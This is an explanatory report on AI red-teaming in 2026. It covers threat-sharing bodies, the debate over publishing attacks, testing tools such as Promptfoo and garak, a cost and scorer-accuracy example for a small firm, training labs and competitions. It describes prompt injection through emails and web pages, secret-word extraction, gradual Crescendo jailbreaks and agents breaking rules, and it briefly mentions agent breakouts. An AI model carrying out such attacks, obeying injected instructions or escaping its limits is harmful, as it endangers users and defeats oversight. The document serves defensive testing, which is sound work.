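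Existing information-sharing organisations would prefer to do the job themselves. IT-ISAC, the IT industry's centre, made its case in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, published soon after the Action Plan. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under competition and export control law, though he said he was not lobbying for specific measures (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Both organisations run channels that a new centre might compete with. They may well be right about speed, since the federal plan had produced only a memo in its first six months or so, but relying on existing channels would also keep the current limits on who can see what.

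The government moved faster on another project, Gold Eagle, launching it in July 2026. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it, and AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle handles software flaws discovered by AI. It removes duplicate reports, checks that the flaws are real and helps distribute patches, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It discloses flaws through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, where some of Sinha's co-authors work.

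Gold Eagle could help with a flaw like the outdated FFmpeg component, but it isn't meant to record cases where a customer service agent obeys hidden instructions. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House declined to say which companies are taking part. A small firm can install a patch without that list, but it might want to know whether its suppliers are on it.

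Responsibility for AI security within the government is also unsettled. The White House set up an AI task force in the autumn, and Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that public discussions of it have left out CISA. Experts told him that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. On 12 November, the task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and ways for infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA notes that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Voluntary sharing evidently did not make those incidents public quickly, though the companies may have shared them privately with one another.

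### Who publishes attack data

With so much sharing behind closed doors, public collections of attacks come largely from universities. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, looked for red-teaming datasets on Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two sites where researchers share data and code. After removing duplicates and unsuitable projects, they had 107 datasets and repositories:

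| Origin | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academia alone | 39 | 36% |
| Academia with industry | 34 | 32% |
| Industry alone | 19 | 18% |
| Open-source communities | 15 | 14% |

Companies contributed to 53 of the 107 publications, almost half. They published relatively few on their own, even though the largest red teams work for companies. The researchers note that industry red teaming is often confidential.

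They then invited 76 people for interviews, and 22 accepted. Only three of the 16 invited from industry agreed (19%), compared with 19 of the other 60 (32%). That fits the idea that companies are reluctant to talk, but with so few invitations the difference could easily be chance. Two of the researchers did the work at IBM, one as an intern, so the team had some ties to industry.

The count is a poor guide to the attacks that worry a company with an agent. The researchers were interested in harmful language, so they left out security exploits, code generation and work that combined text with other media. They also searched only for the phrase "red teaming", so they may have missed collections that use another label. Of the 22 people they interviewed, 19 worked on single-message attacks. Collections of such messages are little help in testing whether an email assistant follows hidden instructions.

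Academic interests may also affect how long a collection stays useful. One postdoctoral researcher told the interviewers he felt work that was "all about rewriting prompts" contributed little technically. Many researchers would probably agree, since journals and conferences reward new methods. But a small company may need someone to rewrite last year's attacks so that they test this year's models.

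### The argument over publishing attacks and tools

Publishing an attack helps attackers as well as people who want to test for it. In ordinary software, the usual compromise is to wait for a patch before publishing. That works less well with AI, because many flaws have no full fix and a published jailbreak may remain useful for a long time. The problem is worst with open models, because an attacker can keep using the old version even if the developer trains a safer one.

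Some findings could do a great deal of damage if they spread, such as a prompt that reliably gets a model to produce instructions for a biological weapon. Others, such as a prompt that gets a model to insult a customer, would do limited damage. The Frontier Model Forum aims to develop some resources that it considers too sensitive to publish but would share with others working on AI safety and security. It has also proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests, which its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes as information for the public, information for trusted experts only, and information that stays private.

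The usual reply is that attackers already have the material. Some of the people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had become interested in red teaming after seeing jailbreaks online. One had seen Reddit users post conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed answers about robbery. Another had found an anonymous forum discussing how to "tame" a chatbot, and their team collected the posts for research. Withholding attacks that are already public from defenders would achieve very little. But this reply doesn't apply to a newly discovered attack that only the red team knows about, and the decision to publish matters most in that case.

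Defenders also need the details of an attack to test their systems against it. A company told only that its model is open to "indirect prompt injection through documents" knows roughly what to worry about, but it can't check whether its filter stops the attack or whether a later update brings the problem back. With the exact text of a working attack, it can check both, at least for that wording.

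Sinha and colleagues cite ordinary security testing as a precedent for sharing tools. Metasploit packages known attacks so that testers can launch them easily, and Kali Linux collects many testing programs in one place. Criminals can use both, but the researchers think such tools favour defenders overall because they make it easier to find flaws repeatedly and fix them before an attack. They want AI red teams to release more of their own tools, many of which are unmaintained research code.

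This argument is plausible, but a claim in the paper itself weakens the comparison. Finding a flaw faster helps defenders most when they can then fix it, and Sinha and colleagues say that many AI flaws can't be patched. They also cite a report on ransomware gangs' use of legitimate security tools, so the harms aren't hypothetical. They give no figures comparing the attacks such tools have enabled with those the tools have prevented.

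The decision to publish an attack should probably depend more on what defenders can do with the details than on whether a patch exists. If someone publishes the email injection, thousands of companies with similar assistants can remove live links or require approval before the assistant sends anything, without waiting for the model's developer. If someone publishes a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, a firm that rents the model can do little beyond adding a filter, and the few developers who can retrain the model could have been told privately. Publication after a short delay therefore makes much more sense for attacks on applications than for dangerous jailbreaks.

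A red team can also share its findings without publishing them in full. It can describe the class of attack, the conditions it needs and how often it worked, while leaving out the most effective wording. It can also publish a harmless version that makes an assistant print an agreed word instead of sending data to a stranger. That version tests the same route into the system, but an attacker would have to change it to do harm. The change is often easy, so publishing only the harmless version won't protect a product whose maker ignores the warning.

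### What small firms get from exchanges they cannot join

A company outside the Forum may benefit from what its members share. If Anthropic finds a jailbreak and sends it to OpenAI, OpenAI can train its models to resist it, and every company that rents those models gets the improvement without doing anything. This could help a firm with no testers more than access to the jailbreak itself would. The Forum reports improvements at member firms, which suggests that something like this happens, but it gives no measurements from members' products or their customers' products.

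The benefit is likely to be smaller for flaws in an application, such as the missing permission check at Lenovo. Customers may also not hear that a developer has changed its model in response to a shared attack. If they don't, they can't check whether the change works with their own documents and tools, and they won't know to test for the attack again when they switch suppliers.

Meserole told Congress that water, energy, healthcare and local government bodies with weak defences may not have been worth a skilled attacker's time in the past, but he expects this to change as AI automates more of an attack. If he is right, many of the organisations that most need warnings are outside the exchange he runs.

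Opening the exchange to all of them would probably not solve this, because members would become more cautious about what they shared and a clinic with one IT administrator would have little use for a repository of jailbreaks. The clinic would need someone to choose the attacks that apply to its system, turn them into tests and explain what to change if one succeeds. A sector's existing ISAC or the clinic's software supplier could do this for many organisations at once if the Forum or its members released suitable material to them.

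Until that happens, a small firm's most practical source of attack findings is the company that supplies its model or AI product. Before signing a contract, the firm can ask whether the supplier will tell customers about serious attacks on similar systems, how soon, and whether the warning will include a test they can run. It can also ask for permission to test its own application and for a named contact to receive the results. A supplier that belongs to a closed exchange may be unable to pass on another member's jailbreak, but it can still tell customers which permissions to restrict.

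## Released tools and what a small team needs to run them

A firm that can't join a closed exchange can still download many of the tools that larger red teams use. Most are free, so the firm mainly needs the time and knowledge to run them well. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) compares ten open-source tools and six commercial platforms by licence, latest release and purpose. It contains no test results, so readers can't use it to judge which tool finds more flaws.

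The table combines its release dates with what the developers publish about their tools.

| Tool | Owner and licence | What it examines | What the user needs | Current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Red Teaming Agent | Microsoft; paid cloud service | Models, applications and agents | An Azure account and a list of forbidden actions; basic runs need no code | Still a preview in May 2026 |
| Clarity | Microsoft; open source | The design of a product | Knowledge of the product and its users | Released May 2026 |
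| garak | NVIDIA; Apache 2.0 | Mainly models | Some experience with a command line | Version 0.17.1, October 2026 |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI; MIT | Models, applications and agents | Command line, a connection to the product and a detailed description of it | Version 0.125.1, October 2026 |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute; MIT | Models and agents | Python, and the ability to design a test | Version 0.3.288, November 2026 |

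The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences both let a company use and change the code for free, even in commercial products.

Some of these tools test a model more thoroughly than the product around it. garak, for example, scans a model for jailbreaks, prompt injection and leaks. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial for Red Hat's developers, uses the example of an internal chatbot that a team has built on an open-weight model, which others can download and run. A scan like this is a reasonable first step, but scanning the model alone would not have found the missing permission check behind Lenovo's chatbot.

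Inspect is a general evaluation framework that leaves much of the choice of attacks and success criteria to whoever writes the test. Anthropic's Petri, released as open source in October 2025, runs on Inspect. In Petri, one model puts the model under test into invented situations, playing both the user and the tools, and another scores the conversations for behaviour such as deception. This is useful to people who study how models behave, but a firm that rents its model would learn something about the supplier's model and very little about its own permissions or documents.

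Age and upkeep also matter. Agent Security Index found no published releases for two of the ten open-source tools, FuzzyAI and promptmap, and neither project's code had changed since February. It also warns against putting the web platform of Tencent's scanner A.I.G on the public internet, because the platform has no login. A small team could easily make that mistake and expose its test results to strangers.

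### Clarity and the questions to ask before building

Clarity helps engineers examine a product they are planning, and is the only tool in the table that doesn't attack anything. An engineer uses a desktop app, a web page or a coding agent to discuss the problem with it, along with possible solutions, ways the product could fail and the team's decisions. Several AI "thinkers" then independently look for failures, each from a different angle, such as security, human factors or daily operations. The team groups related failures, traces their causes and plans how to handle them.

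Clarity saves all this as plain text files next to the product's code, so colleagues can review changes to a decision the way they review changes to code. If someone edits the problem statement, Clarity prompts the team to revisit the documents that depend on it.

Microsoft built the tool because the most expensive safety failures it sees almost always stem from early design mistakes, such as giving an agent access to a tool without working out what could go wrong. It gives no figures, but the email assistant fits the pattern. A team that decided at the start to leave live links out of summaries would have blocked the scammer's easiest attack before writing any code.

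Clarity appeals to small teams mainly because they can answer its questions with knowledge they already have. However, they may not recognise a dangerous answer. If a founder insists that the assistant needs every customer's records, the team will still make a bad decision, even if it documents the reasoning well. Microsoft's own example is about two people editing the same paragraph, which isn't a security problem. There appears to be no published test of whether teams that use Clarity build safer products.

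### Microsoft's hosted scanner

The AI Red Teaming Agent runs PyRIT's attacks as a service, so the customer doesn't have to assemble them. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced the first version that April. It used a specially trained model to send hostile prompts to the customer's system and a scorer to calculate an attack success rate. The recommended attacks came in easy, moderate and difficult groups. They tested for harmful content and aimed to succeed in a single turn, so they would have missed the email injection and any attack that builds up over a conversation.

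In November, Microsoft (2025) extended the service to agents and added a wizard that lets people run tests without writing code. The new tests check whether an agent leaks sensitive data, takes prohibited actions, strays from its task or obeys instructions hidden in documents and tool outputs. The service drafts a list of prohibited actions, which the user has to confirm or change before the run. Using the wizard takes no technical background, but reviewing the list takes someone who knows the business well enough to decide, for example, whether an agent may issue a refund without approval.

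The service is convenient partly because it uses simulation. To test for data leaks, it imitates Azure's storage and search tools and fills them with made-up records. To test hidden instructions, it delivers the attack through mock tool calls. This shows whether the agent would follow the instruction, but not whether the company's real database would have blocked the request. The leak scorer also flags text formatted like sensitive data, whether or not the data is real, so it will sometimes flag account numbers that the agent invented.

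Microsoft bills customers for the scoring. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud (preview) (classic)* recommends local runs during development and cloud runs before release. Cloud runs can combine more attacks and risks. The service carries a standard notice that Microsoft offers no service-level agreement for previews and doesn't recommend them for production workloads. These limits matter more to a company that blocks every release until it passes the scan than to one that scans its product twice a year.

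### Promptfoo since OpenAI bought it

Among these tools, Promptfoo probably comes closest to what a small product team needs, because it combines ready-made attacks with a fairly simple way to connect a product. Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* lists four main settings. The target is the system to attack. Each plugin generates one kind of hostile input, and strategies determine how to deliver those inputs, for example over several turns. The purpose is a written description of the product that guides the attacks and the scorer.

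On 9 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring Promptfoo and would build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents. Promptfoo's code page now describes it as part of OpenAI and still lists the MIT licence. OpenAI has since started selling its own managed testing service to large customers. OpenAI's *Red teaming* directs readers who want an open-source tool to Promptfoo.

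Companies that rent models from OpenAI's rivals can still use the tool, which works with Anthropic, Google and Amazon services as well as models on a user's own machine. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, promise to keep supporting a diverse range of providers. OpenAI committed in its announcement to developing the open-source project but didn't mention rival models. If OpenAI ever dropped support for those models, the licence would allow anyone to carry on with a copy of the code.

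The open licence protects users less than it seems to, because a copy would lack the attacks that run only on Promptfoo's servers. According to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, these include the plugins for indirect prompt injection, harmful content and several faults in access control. They also include composite jailbreaks and GOAT, two strategies that Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* recommends.

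The flow of data has also become more sensitive. The promise on Promptfoo's code page that "your prompts never leave your machine" applies to ordinary evaluations, not to red teaming. When a user runs red teaming without an OpenAI key, the product's description, the attack prompts and the product's replies go to Promptfoo's servers for generation and scoring. With a key, most of this material goes to the user's OpenAI account instead. A firm that rents its model from Anthropic will therefore, by default, send its test conversations either to OpenAI or to Promptfoo, which OpenAI owns.

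Users can choose another model for scoring and switch off remote generation, but they lose the attacks that need Promptfoo's servers. Only the paid on-premise version runs every plugin inside the customer's network. Neither company's announcement of the deal covers what OpenAI may do with test conversations, so a firm with confidential data should read the privacy policy first. It should also test with invented customer records, because the scorer receives any records that a successful attack leaks.

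Other testing firms are being acquired too. Agent Security Index lists announced deals for SPLX (by Zscaler), Enkrypt AI (by Anaconda) and Dreadnode (by CrowdStrike). A small company can depend less on any of these firms by keeping its goals, test records and reviewed results in plain files outside the tool.

### A test run at a ten-person company

Suppose a ten-person company sells booking software to veterinary clinics. Its AI assistant uses a rented model to answer questions from clinic staff, look up client records and move appointments. One developer has a week to test it. Everything in the middle column is an assumption.

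| Part of the run | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 goals, 8 rewordings of each goal, 5 repeats of each rewording | 400 conversations |
| Length | 5 turns, each with one call to the product and one to an attacking model | 2,000 calls to the product, 2,000 to the attacking model |
| Scoring | One call per conversation | 400 calls to the scorer |
| Text per call | Product and attacking model: 2,000 tokens read, 300 written. Scorer: 3,000 read, 200 written | 9.2 million tokens read, 1.28 million written |
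| Price | $3 per million tokens read, $15 per million written | About $47 |
| Real failures | 2% of conversations | 8 |
| Scorer's accuracy | Catches 90% of real failures, wrongly flags 5% of the rest | About 27 flags, of which about 7 are real |
| Review | 10 minutes per flag | About 4.5 hours |

The prices are assumed round numbers, so the developer should replace them with the rates in the company's contract. If the product were an agent that made ten model calls per turn, the total would rise to about $236. Even so, computing is a small part of the cost. At an assumed $75 an hour, reviewing the flags costs about $340, and two days spent choosing goals and connecting the product cost $1,200.

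Promptfoo's free version would cover this run. It allows 10,000 probes a month, according to the company's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*, and each probe is one request to the product. At 2,000 requests per run, the developer could do five full runs a month. Using the developer's company's own models for the attacks and scoring doesn't raise the limit, according to Promptfoo's *Configuring Inference*. Five runs are too few to repeat the full test after every code change, so the developer would need a smaller set for daily use.

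Small firms can also pay for a commercial platform, though most would have to ask for a quote. Of the six platforms in Agent Security Index's comparison, only Enkrypt AI publishes prices. It has a free plan and paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month.

### How far to trust the scorer

In the example, nearly three-quarters of the flags are false, even though the scorer sounds accurate. This happens because only eight of the 400 conversations are real failures, while the other 392 are harmless and can be wrongly flagged. The table shows the results for the 400 conversations under other assumptions.

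| Real failures | Share the scorer catches | Share of harmless conversations it flags | Total flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90% | 5% | 27 | 27% |
| 8 | 90% | 1% | 11 | 65% |
| 8 | 50% | 5% | 24 | 17% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 21 | 4% |

The last row could be the same product after a good fix. Real failures have fallen from eight to one, but flags have only fallen from 27 to 21. A manager who saw the tool's attack success rate drop from 6.7% to 5.2% might conclude that the fix had barely worked.

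Results for single goals are even less reliable. Each goal gets 40 conversations, so a goal with no real failures still has an 87% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. Most goals will therefore appear to have at least one failure until someone reads the conversations. The scorer also has a 57% chance of missing at least one of the eight real failures. If it handles one kind of attack badly, its errors won't be independent, and it could miss every instance of that attack.

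Measurements of real scorers are scarce. The closest is a small demonstration in *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), by the security firm NVISO, which used Promptfoo to test an application's access controls. The tool reported that 93.33% of the tests had passed. A manual check found one successful attack that the scorer had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66% and doubled the attack success rate. Those percentages fit a run of 15 tests with two successful attacks, which is far too few to estimate how often the scorer misses one.

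A scorer can also mark safe replies as failures. *Our Security Tests Were Lying to Us*, a post on a personal blog (Jared's AI Journey, 2026), describes a home-made suite that ran 17 jailbreaks against each prompt in a library, at two randomness settings. Only four of 43 combinations of prompt and version passed, but when the author read the replies, all were proper refusals. The scorer added up points for suspicious patterns in the text, and it gave some perfect refusals the maximum risk score. This is one person's account of a crude scorer, and a model used as the scorer would probably have recognised most of the refusals.

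Bullwinkel and colleagues find model scorers less reliable in specialised fields, including cybersecurity, so a scorer may not flag a leaked function name as useful to an attacker. At the veterinary company, the scorer and the developer may both be unable to judge whether a drug dose in a reply would harm a dog, so the company would have to ask a vet.

Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* attributes most scoring errors to missing context. It uses "false positive" for errors in either direction, so its advice also applies to missed attacks. The scorer, OpenAI's gpt-5 by default, gets all its information about the product from what the user has written. "This is a company chatbot for employees" doesn't specify whether an employee may see a colleague's salary. A useful description lists the kinds of user and what each may see. Users can also supply examples of good and bad replies and correct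 individual results by hand.

For some goals, the developer doesn't have to rely on a model's judgement. He could add a client with a very unusual name to one test clinic and run the attacks as a user from another clinic. If a text search finds the name in a reply, the assistant has leaked a record. The search will miss a reply that leaks only the client's phone number, unless the developer also searches for that number.

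### The work that still takes skill

The developer's first hard decision is which ten goals to test. For this product, reading another clinic's records or cancelling a day of appointments would probably do the most damage. Promptfoo lets users enter their own goals and rules, such as a ban on refunds outside company policy, and advises them to be as specific as possible. It also recommends that the description contain everything a human red teamer would need to start work, roughly what a good tester learns in the first days of an engagement.

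Forty conversations per goal are also too few to rule out an attack that works 2% of the time, since such an attack has a 45% chance of failing in all 40. The developer might do better to test five serious goals with twice as many conversations each. But extra conversations won't cover a goal he never thought to test.

Connecting the product is quick in the simplest case described in Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM applications*. The developer gives the product's web address, marks where the attack text goes in the request and specifies which part of the response holds the answer. An assistant that requires logins and remembers earlier turns takes more work. Promptfoo's *Red Team Troubleshooting Guide* lists failed logins, rate limits and wrong addresses among the common problems. Some of these are easy to miss. If the login expires halfway through the run and the product replies with apologies,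 the scorer may count them as successful refusals. To catch this, the developer can include a few harmless requests whose answers he knows and check that they still work at the end of the run.

He also needs a copy of the product where a successful attack can't hurt anyone. The assistant in the example can move appointments, so 400 hostile conversations with the live version could disrupt real clinics.

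Diagnosing the seven or so real failures takes a different skill from finding them. Suppose four of them exposed another clinic's records. The underlying fault is probably that the database lets the assistant read every clinic's records, and the lasting fix is for the server to check which clinic the user belongs to. Adding a line to the assistant's instructions forbidding this is quicker and might block the same eight rewordings, but it would leave the database access unchanged. An ordinary web developer who knows nothing about AI can make the server change, but only after reading the conversations closely enough to see that it is needed.

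A small team with one good programmer can therefore do much of this itself. The programmer is most likely to need outside help with setting the goals at the start and judging the flags later. A few hours with an experienced tester at those two points would probably help more than running another thousand conversations.

### Who uses the tools

The published usage figures are large but not very informative. Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, say more than 350,000 developers have used it, 130,000 are active each month, and teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 rely on it. These are the company's own numbers, from the announcement of its sale. Promptfoo also does ordinary quality testing, and the founders don't say how many of the 130,000 have ever run an attack. The Fortune 500 figure covers only America's largest companies, so it doesn't measure use by small ones.

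Agent Security Index counted about 27,000 stars for Promptfoo on the code-sharing site GitHub, 10,000 for garak and 3,200 for Inspect. A star is a bookmark, and people often bookmark software they never install. Download counts would be only a slightly better measure of use, since automated systems can download the same package many times a day. Neither figure shows whether anyone chose sensible goals, reviewed what the tools flagged or fixed a fault.

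Microsoft's customer stories come from big companies. In the April 2025 announcement, a managing director at the consultancy Accenture said the firm was "looking into" the AI Red Teaming Agent. An executive at Blue Yonder, which supplies supply-chain software, later said the service helped his company identify security risks before they became costly. In the April announcement, Microsoft also cited a survey in which 54% of businesses evaluated generative AI models by hand and 26% had begun to use automated methods or used them consistently. The survey covered evaluation in general, and Microsoft didn't break down the results by company size.

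There seems to be no study of how small organisations use these tools or what they find with them. The personal blog with the broken scorer is one of the few detailed accounts from a small user, and its author discovered the problem only by reading the replies. Promptfoo may be able to report how many small teams run attacks more than once, because it records which commands users run and which types of attack they choose, unless they opt out. That data doesn't include the prompts or replies, so it couldn't be used to judge how well the teams had tested.

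## Courses, certificates and practice environments

The developer at the veterinary software company needed the most help with choosing goals and judging flags. Courses in AI red teaming cover some of this, but they mostly teach how to carry out attacks. They range from free videos to classes that cost thousands of dollars. Some lead to a certificate, but an employer can learn little from it without knowing whether the holder had to break into a system to earn it.

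### Free and low-cost courses

NVIDIA and Microsoft both taught the subject at Black Hat, a security conference, before they offered it more widely. NVIDIA's AI red team held a two-day class there in 2023, with more than 20 interactive notebooks and 200 slides. It started with the basics of handling arrays of numbers in Python and ended with attacks on language models. Academic research supplied many of the topics, such as extraction (copying a model by querying it) and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). The trainers said most people were just beginning to learn about securing such systems.

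NVIDIA sells an eight-hour online course, *Exploring Adversarial Machine Learning*, for $90. NVIDIA (2026) describes it as accessible to both data scientists and security practitioners, who build some attacks themselves. It uses Python libraries for machine learning, so a tester who has never programmed in Python would probably struggle. In *Overview of AI Security Courses*, reworr calls it the best option for studying the field in depth. This is one learner's opinion, but it is independent of the sellers. The same reviewer found the language-model exercises from PortSwigger, a web security company, unrealistic and suspected the company added them because the topic was fashionable.

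Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming 101* is free and easier to start. The ten-episode series came out in July 2025, and its cases include a chatbot that someone persuaded to offer an SUV for a dollar. Two episodes explain red teaming and how generative models work, four teach attacks, three show how to automate attacks with PyRIT, and only one covers defences. Viewers will therefore learn much more about how to attack an assistant than how to fix it.

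Google Cloud offers a course with no prerequisites that teaches security leaders to develop an AI security strategy. The videos in most of its courses are free, but the labs require a paid subscription or credits. For training in attacks, Google worked with Hack The Box, which sells security exercises. In *Full AI Red Teamer Job Role Path now available*, Hack The Box announced 12 hands-on modules covering prompt injection, privacy attacks and supply chain risks. The modules contain 230 sections and cost 970 of the site's own credits, according to Hack The Box's *AI Red Teamer*.

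### Inside a practice lab

Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs* contains exercises from a course that the company's staff taught at Black Hat in 2024. Anyone can download them. The learner attacks an assistant through a chat window, and the twelve exercises use four kinds of attack:

| Exercises | What the learner has to do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | Persuade the assistant to reveal a password file | Easy, then medium |
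| 2 and 8 | Extract a secret word from the developer's hidden instructions | Easy, then medium |
| 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 | Lead the model gradually to a forbidden answer | Three easy, one medium, one hard |
| 6, 11 and 12 | Plant instructions in a mock web page that the assistant reads | Easy, medium and hard |

Learners can solve exercise 1 with social engineering, for example by claiming to be an administrator who has lost the file. In exercise 2, they disguise the request or the answer. A filter that looks for the secret word may not recognise it spelled backwards.

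Exercises 3 to 5 use the gradual Crescendo strategy. In two of them, the learner tries to get instructions for making a weapon, and in the other, the learner only tries to make the model swear about inflation. This shows that one method can serve very different goals. Microsoft switches off the safety filters for these three exercises, so the learner has to overcome only the model's own training. In exercise 6, the learner edits a web page instead of trying to persuade the assistant in conversation.

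The remaining exercises repeat these attacks against stronger defences, so one technique may no longer be enough to get the password file or the secret word. In exercises 9 and 10 the guardrails are back on. A refusal could come from the model or from a filter around it, and the learner has to work out which before choosing another approach. Exercises 11 and 12 are harder versions of the web page attack.

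Someone who finishes all twelve exercises can carry out the common prompt attacks by hand and adapt them when they fail. Microsoft supplies PyRIT notebooks for exercises 1 and 5, and with small changes these notebooks work for five of the others. They don't cover the secret word or web page attacks, so the learner would have to automate those without them.

The lab teaches much less about planning a test. Every exercise specifies the target and what counts as success, whereas the developer in the veterinary example had to decide both. Only three of the twelve exercises use outside content, although Microsoft found that to be the most reliable way to compromise agents. None of the exercise descriptions mentions an agent that can send mail or change a booking, and none requires the learner to measure a success rate, trace the cause or write a report.

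The free version also lacks the feedback that students got in the classroom, where reviewers could read their conversations, score them and comment. Learners at home have to judge their own success. This is easy when the goal is to extract a secret word, but harder when it is to obtain instructions for a weapon, because a beginner may not be able to tell whether a plausible answer is correct.

To run the lab, learners need Docker (software that runs programs in containers), Python and a paid connection to a model on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft gives GPT-4o as an example, but learners can choose another model, which may make an "easy" exercise quite hard. They can also rewrite the challenges. A company could replace the secret word with an invented customer's address and use the lab to show its developers what a leak looks like.

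### Certificates in attack and in management

The certificates from OffSec and GIAC test whether a candidate can attack an AI system. OffSec released *AI-300*, a course for experienced security professionals, on 31 March 2026. It costs at least $1,749 and contains 50 to 100 hours of material. In the final exam, candidates have 24 hours to compromise a simulated company that uses AI, and must document the weaknesses they find. Evolve Security sells eight weeks of evening classes to prepare for the exam. The $5,250 price includes the OffSec course and one exam attempt.

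SANS Institute's *SEC536* lasts three days, or 18 hours online, and has 15 labs. The first day covers how models process text, how to find AI systems on a network, and how to carry out injections. The second covers jailbreaks, theft of models and badly configured servers. The third includes attacks on agents and on MCP servers, which connect models to other software through a common standard. Students should already understand web security but don't need a background in AI, so the course suits security testers better than machine-learning specialists. Students keep a copy of the labs, along with a few shorter exercises, to practise on afterwards.

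SANS charges $8,780 for a five-day course on cloud security, plus $999 for the certificate. At the same daily rate, SEC536 would cost about $5,300, though SANS may price it differently.

The matching certificate is GIAC's AI Penetration Tester. Candidates have to complete tasks on working lab systems, but four of GIAC's seven written objectives require only that they be "familiar with" a subject. Until 9 February 2027, people can buy the exam only together with a course, so it will be some time before employers can learn much from who holds the certificate. GIAC's August 2026 price list doesn't yet include this exam, but for most of its certificates an attempt costs $999 and a renewal $499. GIAC also has a certificate in AI platform security. *GAIPS Beta FAQs* describes a two-hour, open-book exam that mixes multiple-choice questions with practical tasks.

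ISACA's Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) certificate tests management knowledge. It launched in August 2025 for people who already hold one of two established security certificates, CISM or CISSP. ISACA's *CISMs and CISSPs can now pursue the Advanced in AI Security Management* lists its subjects as governance, risk management, and technologies and controls. Governance makes up 31% of the exam, according to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAISM exam?*. Those who pass pay a $50 application fee, according to ISACA's *How do I become AAISM certified?*.

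| Certificate | Cost | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| OffSec AI Red Teamer | From $1,749 with the course | 24-hour attack on a simulated company |
| GIAC AI Penetration Tester | Probably $999, plus the course for now | Practical tasks on lab systems |
| ISACA AAISM | $459 for members, $599 for others, plus $50 | 90 questions in two and a half hours |

The AAISM exam price and length come from Training Camp, which sells preparation courses. An AAISM holder should be able to write a policy on who may connect an agent to customer records, and to ask a supplier sensible questions about testing. Passing the exam does not show that the holder could get the agent to leak those records. A small company that wants someone to run tests should look for a practical certificate, or ask candidates to attack a demonstration chatbot at the interview.

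### Competitions as training and as a source of attacks

Public competitions let people practise on models they wouldn't otherwise have permission to attack. They also produce large collections of attempts, including failures, which a confidential engagement rarely does.

The best-known early red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that helped organise it, counted 2,244 participants, who held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models. Judges accepted about 2,700 of the conversations, roughly 15%, as successful. The event introduced many people to the subject. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop, which was enough to try some tricks but left little time to improve.

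HackAPrompt, an online contest held in 2023, gave entrants weeks to make a model print a set phrase despite its developer's instructions, at ten levels of difficulty. Because the phrase was harmless, the organisers could publish the attacks with less risk. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 600,000 prompts from about 2,800 people. About 8% of the roughly 560,000 prompts tried in the practice area worked, compared with 83% of the roughly 42,000 formally submitted. The rate was higher for submissions because entrants usually tested a prompt before submitting it, so a reader who saw only the submissions would greatly overestimate how easy the models were to trick.

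The Gray Swan Arena moved from chatbots to agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which nearly 2,000 people sent 1.8 million attacks to 22 agents. More than 60,000 attacks, a little over 3%, got an agent to break its rules, for example by giving access to private data. The organisers turned the strongest attacks into a benchmark and found that many of them also worked on other models. Companies that never took part can therefore benefit too, if they can get tests based on those attacks.

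These success rates don't show that agents in 2025 were safer than chatbots in 2023, because DEF CON counted whole conversations while the other two contests counted single attempts. A skilled attacker who tries 500 small variations before one works also lowers the average success rate, even though the agent has failed.

The Gray Swan averages, about 900 attacks and 30 successes per person, also reveal little about how skill was spread. They would fit either a crowd of similar ability or a few experts among many beginners. A small contest at Black Hat suggests a wide range of ability. According to Bozdemir and Bertollo in *LLMs adversarial testing with HackerOne*, hundreds of people queued to try three increasingly hard prompt injections against the clock, and most failed. Bozdemir and Bertollo work for HackerOne and Hack The Box, which ran the contest, and they give no exact counts.

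A high competition score is reasonable evidence that someone can find prompts that work, but weaker evidence that they could test a company's product, because the organisers have chosen the target, the goal and the scoring. It may also reflect free time as much as talent. The businesses around competitions have reasons to play down this difference. Schulhoff, who created HackAPrompt, leads a six-week course that Learn Prompting recommends as preparation for its red-teaming exam.

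### What employers provide

An employee's time often costs more than the course fee. OffSec's course costs $1,749 and takes 50 to 100 hours, which at $75 an hour would be $3,750 to $7,500 of an employee's time. If the employer doesn't provide that time, the employee has to study in the evenings. Evolve Security's bundle includes 90 days of access to the course, so a student would need to study about four to eight hours a week to finish it.

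Most employers don't seem to give staff time to train. In ISC2's 2025 study, 28% of respondents said their organisations dealt with skills needs by allowing professional development during working hours, a quarter said theirs encouraged free training from security vendors, and 24% said theirs had a budget for internal training. A quarter also said that skills shortages had left them without the time or resources to train staff, which makes the shortages harder to fix.

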